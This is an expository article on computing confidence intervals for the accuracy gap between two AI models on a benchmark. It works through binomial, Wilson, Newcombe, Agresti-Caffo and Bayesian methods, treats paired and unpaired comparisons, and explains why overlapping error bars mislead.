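# Confidence intervals for the accuracy gap between two models on a benchmark

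## What a benchmark score estimates and how its standard error is computed

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure how well an AI model does some kind of work, such as school mathematics, programming or reading comprehension. In the simplest design, a grader scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model's accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly. Developers publish these accuracies when they release a model, and readers use them to rank models.

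Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions. A gets 820 right and B gets 790, so A scores 82.0%, B scores 79.0%, and the accuracy gap is 3.0 percentage points. If the benchmark's makers had written a different 1,000 questions of the same kind, both scores and the gap between them would have been a little higher or lower. We can use statistics to estimate, at least in part, how much they would vary, and the calculation for the gap starts from the calculation for a single score.

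The standard error of a score is the standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) that the score would have if we repeated the measurement many times with fresh random draws. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure meant to contain the true value in 95% of those repetitions. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval does contain the true value, and a procedure labeled 95% may have a coverage of only 90%. Statisticians check for such failures by simulation, where they set the true value themselves and can count how often the intervals miss it.

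### Two things a score can estimate

"The true value" can mean two things. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the model may solve an item on one try and miss it on the next, and each item has its own probability of a right answer. The fixed-benchmark target is the average of those probabilities over the 1,000 items, which is the model's expected accuracy on exactly these questions. The population target is the model's expected accuracy on the wider set of questions that the 1,000 items represent, such as all word problems of a certain level.

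An extreme case shows the difference between the fixed-benchmark target and the population target. Suppose model A solves the same 820 items on every run and fails the same 180. Every run then scores 82.0%, so the fixed-benchmark target is known exactly. The population target is still uncertain, because A might solve a different number of another 1,000 questions. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, works through a similar case in which a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. The score is always one half, yet an interval that treats the problems as a fresh random draw has a substantial width. Real models are less consistent, but Ye points out that their success probabilities do cluster near 0 and 1.

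*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction. It calls accuracy on the test's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on that kind of question "generalized accuracy". NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the ordinary interval, computed from the simple average of the scores, was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

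The usual formula assumes the population target. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly supposes that the items were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, likewise describes benchmark sets as finite samples from an underlying distribution. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a cheaper version of a model has lost accuracy, defines accuracy through independent draws from one distribution of questions. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, instead treat a benchmark as a finite population. They aim to save money by asking a model only a well-chosen subset of the questions and inferring how it would have done on the full set.

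The right target depends on the claim. Ye uses the fixed-benchmark target for reports on a published benchmark for its own sake and for comparisons of two models on the same problems, and the population target when the problems stand in for a class of tasks. That division seems sensible, though people who read that A beats B by 3 points mostly want to know about the class of tasks. The population target treats the questions as a random sample from all possible questions, but hardly anyone builds a benchmark that way. People write the questions, collect them from exams or scrape them from websites. If the collection leans toward one sort of question, the standard error does not reflect that.

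### The binomial standard error

Draw one item at random from the population, and let p be the probability that the model answers it correctly. The score on that item is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average is p. Variance is the average squared distance from the average. A right answer is 1 − p away and a wrong answer is p away, which gives

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

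For n independent items the variances add up, so the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The variance of the accuracy is therefore p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the binomial standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Because p is unknown, analysts substitute the observed accuracy. For model A, 0.82 × 0.18 is 0.1476. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0121, or 1.2 percentage points.

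By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual draws. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For model A, that is 82.0% plus or minus 2.4 points, or 79.6% to 84.4%.

The derivation allows items to differ in difficulty, because each item is drawn at random and p already averages over the hard and easy items that could come up. But the draws must be independent, and they aren't when, for example, ten questions share one reading passage.

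Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. If A had scored 82.0% on 4,000 items, its standard error would have been 0.6 points, half as large, and its interval 80.8% to 83.2%. Halving it again would take 16,000 items. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models that differed only in their random starting values, saved each one at 21 points during training, and averaged the size of the 95% intervals over all 210 versions. The average was plus or minus 8.3 points on COPA, which has 100 items, and plus or minus 0.9 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042. With about a hundred times as many items, the interval was about a ninth as wide, close to the tenth that the square root predicts (the models' accuracies on the two tests were not quite the same).

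The standard error also depends on accuracy, though less than on the number of items. The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the model gets half the items right and falls to 0.09 at 90%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the small models in Madaan and colleagues' study finished training at about 12% and had an average interval of plus or minus 4.0 points, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 58.5% and had an interval of plus or minus 7.5 points.

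### Scores with partial credit

Some graders give partial credit. The F1 score for reading comprehension, for instance, measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, and it can take any value from 0 to 1. The variance of an item's score is then no longer p(1 − p), so the analyst estimates it from the scores by summing the squared differences between each item's score and the mean, then dividing by n − 1. The square root of this variance is the sample standard deviation, and dividing that by √n gives the standard error.

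The binomial formula overstates the standard error when items can earn partial credit. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number, so scores with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), which they reach only when every score is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose that on 1,000 items, half the answers earn 0.6 and half earn 1.0. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the standard error is 0.63 points. The binomial formula would give 1.26 points, twice the correct value. For right-or-wrong items, the binomial formula and the sample standard deviation give the same standard error except for the trivial difference between dividing by n and by n − 1, so there is little reason not to use the sample standard deviation everywhere.

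Miller noticed that Meta's researchers had used the binomial formula for all their standard errors, including those for fractional scores. On Qasper, a long-document test that Meta scored by F1, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 39.3 ± 18.1 for the smallest Llama 3 model, 49.0 ± 18.5 for the middle one and 18.5 ± 14.4 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These half-widths match what the binomial formula gives for 28 items. The correct intervals would probably have been narrower, but calculating by how much would require the item-level scores.

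### Perfect scores and short tests

Substituting the observed accuracy for p works well at 82% on 1,000 items, but it can give a badly misleading interval on a short test. If a model answers 20 out of 20 items correctly, its observed accuracy is 1, so the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0 and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model never errs. The same zero-width interval appears in Meta's long-context results, which list OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o at 100.0 ± 0.0 on a test of retrieving several facts hidden in a long text.

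A near-perfect score causes a different problem, because the interval can extend past 100%. In the same set of results, GPT-4 has 95.2 ± 9.1 on QuALITY, a reading test, so the upper limit is 104.3%. (The figures fit 20 right answers out of 21.) Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, where CLT is the central limit theorem, give the exact condition: the interval extends past 100% whenever the share of wrong answers is below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). This happens for scores above 84% with 20 items, but only for scores above 99.6% with 1,000 items, so model A is not affected.

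A better interval has existed since 1927, when the statistician Edwin Wilson published it. Wilson's idea was to leave p in the standard error and ask which values of p are compatible with the data. A value of p belongs to the interval if the observed accuracy, written a, lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error computed at that p:

|a − p| ≤ 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p, whose solution is the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, its limits are

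( a + z²/2n ± z √( a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval has a lower limit of n/(n + z²) = 20/23.84, or 83.9%, and an upper limit of 100%, which is a plausible range after 20 right answers in a row. For GPT-4's result on QuALITY, again taking it as 20 out of 21, the interval is 77.3% to 99.2%. The centre of the interval is shifted from the observed score toward 50%, and the shift is larger for shorter tests.

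In 1934 Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson used the exact binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. Their lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of scoring as high as this one did or higher, and their upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of scoring as low or lower. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit solves p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 83.2%. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% for any n and any p, but its intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

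A 95% Bayesian interval contains the true accuracy with 95% probability, given a prior, which states how plausible each accuracy was before the test. The uniform prior treats all accuracies from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, after r right answers and w wrong ones, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + w, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 20 right answers out of 20, the limits are 83.9% and 99.9%. Many people misread ordinary confidence intervals as giving the same kind of probability, but the 95% there describes the procedure, not any one interval.

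| Method | 20 right out of 20 | 820 right out of 1,000 (model A) |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial standard error | 100% to 100% | 79.6% to 84.4% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 79.5% to 84.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 79.5% to 84.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 79.5% to 84.3% |

For model A the choice of method moves the limits by a tenth of a point.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how badly the ordinary interval does between these extremes. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of right-or-wrong results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. They repeated the whole simulation five times with different random seeds. On every simulated test, they computed intervals by the ordinary formula, Wilson's method, Clopper and Pearson's method, the Bayesian method and the bootstrap.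 The bootstrap draws new sets of n results from the observed ones, with replacement, thousands of times, and takes the interval from the spread of the resulting averages.

On tests of 100 items, the ordinary intervals with a nominal level of 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap also did poorly, as expected, because resampling 20 right answers always gives 20 right answers and therefore an interval of zero width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage even on the smallest tests. Clopper-Pearson intervals tended to be too wide, which follows from their guarantee of at least nominal coverage. The recommendation was to use Wilson or Bayesian intervals routinely, since both take only a line or two of code.

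The 92.5% figure is an average over easier and harder cases, since uniformly drawn accuracies include many near 0% and 100%, where the ordinary formula performs worst. The uniform draw also favors the Bayesian method, because it matches that method's prior exactly. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew the accuracies from other distributions, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still covered at least as well as the ordinary ones. They accept the ordinary formula for benchmarks with thousands of items, but don't name a number of items at which it becomes safe. As the condition for overshooting 100% shows, that number depends on how close the score is to 0% or 100%.

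Short tests are common because questions that can still challenge a strong model are expensive to write and grade. Bowyer and colleagues list the AIME mathematics competition, with 15 problems; MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning contests; and FrontierMath, with around 300 research-level problems and fewer than three in some categories.

### How error bars entered benchmark reports

The binomial formula is old, but reports on large language models have only recently begun to use it. In June 2024, Madaan and colleagues complained that papers seldom gave more than a single number per benchmark. They computed intervals with both the bootstrap and the formula, and found that the two converged when the number of bootstrap samples was large. The two also nearly match in a more recent example. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 639 clinical questions, reports a score of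 56.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a bootstrap interval of 52.3% to 59.9%. The formula gives 52.2% to 59.8%.

A month later Meta adopted the formula for Llama 3, citing Madaan and colleagues, and reported a plus-or-minus figure with most of its benchmark scores. The passage on "significance estimates" in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is more careful than the practice it started. Meta's researchers acknowledge that scores are not strictly normally distributed, because they must lie between 0 and 1, and they omit intervals for scores that are not simple averages. They also note that their intervals "lower bound the actual variation in the capability estimate", because the choice of questions is only one source of variation.

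That warning is broadly right for right-or-wrong items and the population target, but it doesn't hold in general. With partial credit, the binomial formula overstates the variation from the choice of questions. For the fixed-benchmark target, it includes that variation even though there is none. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, concluded in November 2024 that some of Meta's intervals were probably too wide and that others, on reading tests with several questions per passage, were probably too narrow. Miller asked developers to report the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and noted that Inspect, a widely used evaluation toolkit, already computed the standard error correctly.

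Two years on, only some benchmarks report uncertainty estimates. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, calls adoption "uneven". *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that itself publishes bootstrap intervals, says leaderboards typically have no uncertainty estimates. Among benchmarks that ask models to build video games, a survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), found intervals for GameDevBench scores but not for GameCraft-Bench scores.

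Scores for the leading models are also reported sometimes with intervals and sometimes without. In November 2026, the summary on the *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Anthropic's newest model first of 74 with an index score of 65 and gave no interval. The AA-3D leaderboard, which ranks models on 55 tasks of building interactive 3D scenes, does include intervals. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 around the same model's rating of 1,271. The binomial formula does not apply to these Elo ratings, which rank competitors against one another.

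Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 reports scores averaged over five trials by default, if the second-hand account by the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) is accurate. Averaging reduces the variance caused by the model's inconsistency between trials, but not the variance caused by which questions are on the test. It also means that a right-or-wrong item can score 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, up to 1. A reader who knows only the average and the number of items can still apply the binomial formula, with n as the number of items and not the number of answers. If the items are independent, the resulting interval for the population target will be, if anything, somewhat too wide.

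## Computing the interval for a gap when the two scores are treated as independent

Model A's score of 82.0% has a binomial standard error of 1.21 percentage points, and model B's score of 79.0% has one of 1.29 points. An error in either score affects the 3.0-point gap. If the questions happened to favor A but not B, the gap is too large, whereas if they happened to favor both, the errors partly cancel.

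### Why the variances add

Suppose each score is off from its true value by exactly one point, upward or downward with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. The four combinations of errors are equally likely. In two of them, both scores err in the same direction and the gap is exactly right. In the other two, the gap is off by two points, once upward and once downward. The average squared error of the gap is therefore (0 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2, which is the sum of the two scores' variances, each equal to 1. The standard deviation of the gap is √2, or about 1.41 points. Adding the two standard deviations would give 2 points, which is too large because the errors cancel in half the cases.

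The general argument takes one more line of algebra. Write e_A for the amount by which A's score misses A's true accuracy, and e_B for B's miss. The gap then misses by e_A − e_B, and

(e_A − e_B)² = e_A² + e_B² − 2e_A e_B.

Averaged over many repetitions, the first two terms become the two variances. The average of e_A e_B is the covariance of the scores, which is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction. If the scores are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and that is zero because each miss averages zero. The variances therefore add, even though the gap is a difference:

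SE_gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ).

Miller gives this formula for what he calls a naive comparison of two models. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors.

The variances of A's and B's scores are 1.476 and 1.659 squared points. They sum to 3.135, whose square root is 1.77. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.5, so the unpaired 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to +6.5 points.

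Because the interval includes zero, the gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The equivalent significance test divides the gap by its standard error, which gives a z-score of 1.69, below the 1.96 needed for significance. If the two models were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap of at least 3.0 points in either direction about 9% of the time. But the interval also includes a gap of 6 points, so the result is not evidence that the models are equally accurate. The 5% level suits a single comparison, and a leaderboard with many pairs of models needs a stricter one.

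The two tests can have different numbers of items. If B had scored 79.0% on only 200 items, its standard error would be 2.88 points and the interval for the gap would be −3.1 to +9.1. Testing A on more items would barely narrow the interval, because B's standard error alone contributes plus or minus 5.6 points. Miller also uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the 5,000 mathematics problems of MATH and trails by 3.1 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval. With Miller's standard errors, the unpaired interval for the MATH gap is +0.6 to +4.4. The interval for the HumanEval gap is −11.7 to +5.5, so that gap could easily be chance even though it is the larger of the two.

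### What "independent" assumes

The calculation for A and B assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, that the items are unrelated to each other, and that each item contributes one independent answer per model. People tend to call all three assumptions "independence," but any one can fail while the other two hold.

The models' errors are unrelated if each model gets its own random draw of items. Miller notes that an analyst can then test the difference between two published scores even if the reports used different subsets of the questions. But both draws must come from the same pool. LiveBench's tasks, for example, are updated frequently. If A were tested on an earlier version and B on a later one, their errors might well be unrelated, but the gap would combine the difference between the models with the difference between the versions, and no standard error would reflect this.

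If both models answer the same 1,000 items, as A and B did, their errors are usually related. A test with many hard questions lowers both scores, for example. The covariance is then positive, but the formula treats it as zero, so the interval is too wide. An analyst who has the item-level results can avoid this with a paired interval, which uses the difference between the two models on each item. The interval can also be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues point out that negatively correlated results would increase the variance of the gap, as might occur if each model were strong where the other was weak.

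The binomial formula for each model's standard error assumes that the items are independent of one another. Ten questions about one reading passage form a cluster, and a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. These questions provide less information than ten questions on ten different passages, but the formula treats them the same. Both models' standard errors are then too small, and the standard error of the gap usually is too.

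The last assumption fails when an evaluator runs the test several times and counts every answer as a new item. Suppose A and B each answer all 1,000 items five times and still average 82.0% and 79.0%. With n = 5,000, the standard error of the gap drops to 0.79 points and the interval becomes +1.4 to +4.6, which excludes zero. But the test still has only 1,000 questions, and if they happen to suit A, asking them again doesn't correct for that. Miller warns that a standard error pooled over all the answers is wrong for this reason.

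Testing both models on the same items usually makes the unpaired interval too wide, while clustered items and repeated runs counted as independent items make it too narrow. When more than one assumption fails, the total scores alone don't show which error is larger.

### When only the totals are available

Analysts often have to treat the two scores as independent because developers tend to announce one accuracy per benchmark, without the list of correctly answered items that a paired interval requires. Bowyer and colleagues identify this situation, and the one where the models were tested on different questions, as the cases for treating the scores as independent.

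Zhang and Niu (2025) worked under this constraint in *Let Androids Dream*. Their method helps a model interpret cartoons, posters and other images with an implied meaning. The model describes the image, looks up background knowledge, partly on the web, and then reasons about what the image implies. On II-Bench, a benchmark with 1,399 questions, the method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 63.5% to 81.2%. To test the difference, Zhang and Niu converted the percentages back to numbers of right answers. The 81.2% corresponds to 1,136 right answers, and the 63.5% to either 888 or 889, since both round to 63.5%.

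They then ran a two-proportion z-test, which differs slightly from the unpaired interval. The test measures how surprising the gap would be if both systems had the same true accuracy, so it estimates that one accuracy from all the answers together. This pooled accuracy is 72.3% (2,024 right answers out of 2,798), which gives the gap a standard error of 1.69 points. The observed gap of 17.7 points is 10.48 times the standard error. The unpaired interval, which keeps the two accuracies separate, is 14.5 to 21.0 points. For A and B, pooling changes the standard error by about a thousandth of a point.

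The other comparisons show how much the uncertainty depends on the number of items. Zhang and Niu also tested the method on a small set of 50 Chinese questions, where it raised GPT-4o-mini from 42% to 52%. The z-score for this 10-point gain is only 1.00, and the unpaired interval runs from −9.5 to +29.5 points. On the full Chinese benchmark of 800 questions, the gain was 18.2 points, with a z-score of 7.29. On II-Bench, the improved GPT-4o-mini scored 0.2 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 81.0%, and the interval runs from −2.7 to +3.1 points.

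Zhang and Niu acknowledge that their test ignores that both systems answered the same items. They call it conservative if the systems tend to succeed on the same items, which they consider typical but could not check without item-level results. This hardly matters for a z-score of 10, but it matters a great deal for a gap like A's lead over B, where the z-score is 1.69 and a somewhat smaller standard error would make the lead statistically significant.

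### Why overlapping intervals don't show that a gap is noise

Overlapping error bars are a bad reason to conclude that the gap between two models is noise. Many charts give each model its own error bar, and many readers would draw that conclusion here because A's 95% interval, 79.6% to 84.4%, overlaps B's, 76.5% to 81.5%. The unpaired interval for this gap does include zero, but the overlap alone doesn't establish that.

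Two separate intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, which for A and B is 2.4 + 2.5 = 4.9 points. The unpaired interval excludes zero when the gap exceeds the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, which is 3.5 points. The plain sum of the half-widths is always larger, just as the two short sides of a right triangle together are longer than the long side, so the overlap rule is always stricter. In effect, it requires the gap to exceed the combined error when both scores miss by their full margins in opposite directions, which is much rarer than either miss alone.

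For gaps between 3.5 and 4.9 points, checking whether the two models' intervals overlap is misleading, because they overlap even though the unpaired interval for the gap excludes zero. If A had scored 83.0%, its interval would have been 80.7% to 85.3%, which still overlaps B's, but the unpaired interval for the 4.0-point gap would have been +0.6 to +7.4 points.

Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap rule with the standard test for independent estimates. When the two intervals do not overlap, the difference is always significant under the standard test, but it can also be significant when they do overlap. The overlap rule therefore produces fewer false positives and misses more real differences. With standard errors like those of A and B, the 95% intervals of two equally accurate models would fail to overlap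 in only about 0.6% of repetitions, whereas the standard test at the 5% level would give a false positive in 5%. If A were truly 5 points better, the separate intervals would fail to overlap in only 52% of repetitions, whereas the unpaired interval for the gap would exclude zero in 81%.

Schenker and Gentleman accept the overlap rule for formal testing only when the analyst knows its defects and lacks the information for a proper test. Two labeled 95% intervals provide that information, at least when the scores are independent. The half-width of the 95% interval for the gap is then the square root of the sum of the two squared half-widths. As a rougher visual check, when the two intervals are about equally long, the gap is significant if they overlap by less than about 0.6 of a half-width.

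You can also choose intervals for which the overlap rule roughly works. If the two standard errors are equal, each interval must extend 1.39 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, a confidence level of about 83%. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a simulation study from ecology, arrived at 84%. In one typical set of 10,000 simulated comparisons, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time and the 84% intervals 95.4%. A chart with 84% intervals would suit readers who compare models, but it would mislead those who want to know how uncertain a single score is.

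*A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a 2026 guide for authors and reviewers, still lists this misreading among common false interpretations of confidence intervals.

Bars that show one standard error each way can lead readers to the opposite mistake, which is to think a gap is significant when it isn't. These bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time. A's bar would run from 80.8% to 83.2% and B's from 77.7% to 80.3%, so they would not overlap, even though the gap is not significant. If two models were equally accurate, their bars would still not overlap about 16% of the time.

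*Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports a study in which 473 published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine adjusted a figure on a website until the difference between two averages with error bars looked just statistically significant. Many did not adequately distinguish standard-error bars from confidence intervals. Many also overlooked whether the averages came from separate groups or from the same people measured twice, which is like the difference between testing two models on different items and testing them on the same ones.

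In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026), who studies AI evaluation at the Université de Montréal, reports that AI developers mostly plot standard-error bars, which are shorter than 95% intervals. Many charts don't specify what their bars show. Scale AI's full leaderboard labels them only a "range", and a note from Anthropic mentions bootstrap sampling without stating whether the result is a standard error or an interval. The only report Arawjo found with labeled 95% intervals was from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Arawjo advises readers to double the length of a standard-error bar before comparing models. This gives an approximate 95% interval, but requiring two such intervals not to overlap is still stricter than testing the gap itself. Arawjo acknowledges in a footnote that two scores can differ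 significantly even if their 95% intervals overlap slightly.

### Intervals for short tests

The unpaired formula uses the binomial standard error, so it is also unreliable on short tests. Suppose A answers all 20 items correctly and B answers 17. A's standard error is zero, so the interval for the 15-point gap, −0.6 to +30.6, reflects only the uncertainty in B's score. If both models answered all 20 correctly, the interval would run from 0 to 0, even though 20 questions can't establish that the models are exactly equal.

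In 1998 the statistician Robert Newcombe compared eleven methods for the difference between two independent proportions and proposed one that builds on the Wilson interval. Write a and b for the two observed accuracies, l_A and u_A for the lower and upper Wilson limits of A, and l_B and u_B for those of B. Newcombe's hybrid score interval is

lower limit = (a − b) − √( (a − l_A)² + (u_B − b)² )

upper limit = (a − b) + √( (u_A − a)² + (b − l_B)² ).

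The true gap is smaller than the measured gap if A's true accuracy is below its score and B's is above its score. The lower limit therefore uses the distance from A's score down to A's lower limit and the distance from B's score up to B's upper limit. The upper limit uses the other two distances. Each pair of distances combines as standard errors do, as the square root of the sum of their squares. If binomial intervals replaced the Wilson intervals, the formula would reduce to the simple one.

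The Wilson interval is 83.9% to 100% for A's 20 out of 20 and 64.0% to 94.8% for B's 17 out of 20. The lower limit of the gap is 15 − √(16.1² + 9.8²) = −3.8 points. A's score is already 100%, so the upper limit depends only on the 21.0 points between B's score and its lower limit, which gives 15 + 21.0 = +36.0 points. The choice between this method and the simple formula can determine whether the interval excludes zero. If B had 16 right answers, the simple interval would be +2.5 to +37.5 and would exclude zero, while Newcombe's lower limit would be just below zero.

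*Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions* (Agresti and Caffo, 2000) gives a method designed for students to use without solving a quadratic equation. The method adds one right and one wrong answer to each model's results and then applies the simple formula. A's score becomes 21 out of 22 and B's becomes 18 out of 22, which gives an interval of −4.7 to +32.0 percentage points.

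| Method | 20 of 20 against 17 of 20 | 820 of 1,000 against 790 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | −0.6 to +30.6 | −0.5 to +6.5 |
| Newcombe | −3.8 to +36.0 | −0.5 to +6.5 |
| Agresti-Caffo | −4.7 to +32.0 | −0.5 to +6.5 |

The choice between the simple interval and Newcombe's makes no visible difference on 1,000 items and a small difference at intermediate sample sizes. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a software guide, applies both methods to a trial in which 36 of 154 patients responded to a treatment and 12 of 77 to a placebo. The simple interval for the difference in response rates is −2.7 to +18.3 points, and Newcombe's is −3.6 to +17.5. The guide does not recommend the simple method.

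Agresti and Caffo calculated the coverage of these intervals for a wide range of true accuracies. With 20 items per model, nominal 95% intervals contained the true gap 92.4% of the time on average for the simple formula, 95.3% for Newcombe's and 95.6% for their own. The simple formula's coverage was below 93% for 40% of the pairs of true accuracies, against 2% for Newcombe's and 0.2% for theirs. The three methods give intervals of almost equal average length at this test size, so the simple formula's lower coverage comes from where it places the interval. It always centers the interval on the observed gap. The Agresti-Caffo interval is centered closer to zero, and Newcombe's usually is too, although it can shift the other way when both scores are high, as it does for 20 against 17.

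The two better methods are close in quality. The Agresti-Caffo interval rarely covers too little, but its coverage can be well above 95% when both true accuracies are near 0% or 100%, and on tests this short that already happens when they average above about 80%. Newcombe's interval also tends to over-cover, but less so overall, and Agresti and Caffo consider it slightly preferable where over-coverage is a concern. It can still be the longer of the two, as it is by about 3 points for 20 against 17. Its coverage falls short mainly when one model is almost always right and the other almost never is, and the gap is then obvious without an interval. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015) later found Newcombe's interval comparable to the more complicated Miettinen-Nurminen method in both coverage and precision.

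### Simulated comparisons and the odds ratio

Bowyer and colleagues extended their simulations of short tests to two independent models, drawing each model's accuracy separately from a uniform distribution. On the smallest tests, the simple interval's coverage was far below the nominal level. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multipliers of Student's t distribution, a standard correction for small samples, improved coverage but produced intervals more than 100 points wide on the smallest tests.

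The Bayesian method did well at every test size. It draws a few thousand values from the posterior distribution of each model's accuracy and subtracts B's from A's pair by pair. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the differences. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this method for small tests. They mention Newcombe's interval as a good alternative but say that standard libraries don't include it. However, the *confint_proportions_2indep* function in the Python library statsmodels now computes it by default and offers the Agresti-Caffo interval as an option.

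Two accuracies drawn uniformly and independently differ by 33 points on average, so most of the simulated pairs are much further apart than neighbors on a leaderboard. Agresti and Caffo noted that averaging over all pairs can hide poor performance where the true difference is small, which is often the case people care about, so their study also examined coverage for fixed small differences. The coverage of their interval still seldom fell much below 95%, while that of the simple interval often did.

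The same simulations covered a second measure, the odds ratio. A model's odds are its probability of a right answer divided by its probability of a wrong one, and an odds ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. A's odds are 0.82/0.18 = 4.56 and B's are 0.79/0.21 = 3.76, so the odds ratio is 1.21. The two measures diverge near the top of the scale. A model at 98% also leads one at 95% by 3 points, but it makes fewer than half as many mistakes, and the odds ratio is 2.6.

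The central limit theorem does not apply directly to an odds ratio. The usual method for small samples inverts Fisher's exact test, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but gave intervals that were too wide, especially on short tests. The Bayesian draws again came close to the nominal coverage. On long tests the calculation is simpler, because the logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately normal, and its standard error is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. Model A got 820 questions right and 180 wrong, and model B got 790 right and 210 wrong. The standard error is therefore 0.113, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.97 to 1.51. This interval includes 1, which is consistent with the interval for the gap including 0.

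The Bayesian draws also give the probability that A is better than B, which is the share of draws in which A's accuracy is higher. This probability is about 95% when A and B are treated as independent, but the gap is still not significant. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% of the draws at each end, and B is ahead in about 4.5% of them, so the interval includes zero.

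## What changes when both models answer the same questions

A and B answered the same 1,000 items, so an analyst with the item-level results can count how often they were right or wrong together. Suppose the counts are these:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 730 | 90 | 820 |
| A wrong | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

The totals are still 820 and 790, so the gap is still 3.0 points, but we now also know that A alone is right on 90 items and B alone on 60. These 150 items are called the discordant items. Using the two counts, the 95% interval for the gap is +0.6 to +5.4 points, compared with −0.5 to +6.5 for the unpaired interval. A's lead is now statistically significant, with no additional test questions.

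### Why shared questions make the scores covary

Two models that never interact can still have correlated scores. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each model has a 90% chance of solving an easy question and a 50% chance of solving a hard one. Each model's expected accuracy is 70%. Both models are right on 81% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, which is 53% overall. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions. The extra 4 percentage points are the covariance of the two models' question scores, and they arise only because the same questions are hard for both. If a random draw of questions includes too many hard ones, both scores drop and the gap between them stays about the same.

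With shared items, the covariance that the unpaired formula leaves out has to go back in:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Here A and B are the two models' scores on one randomly drawn item. If the items are independent, dividing the result by n gives the variance of the gap on the whole test, as it does for a single score.

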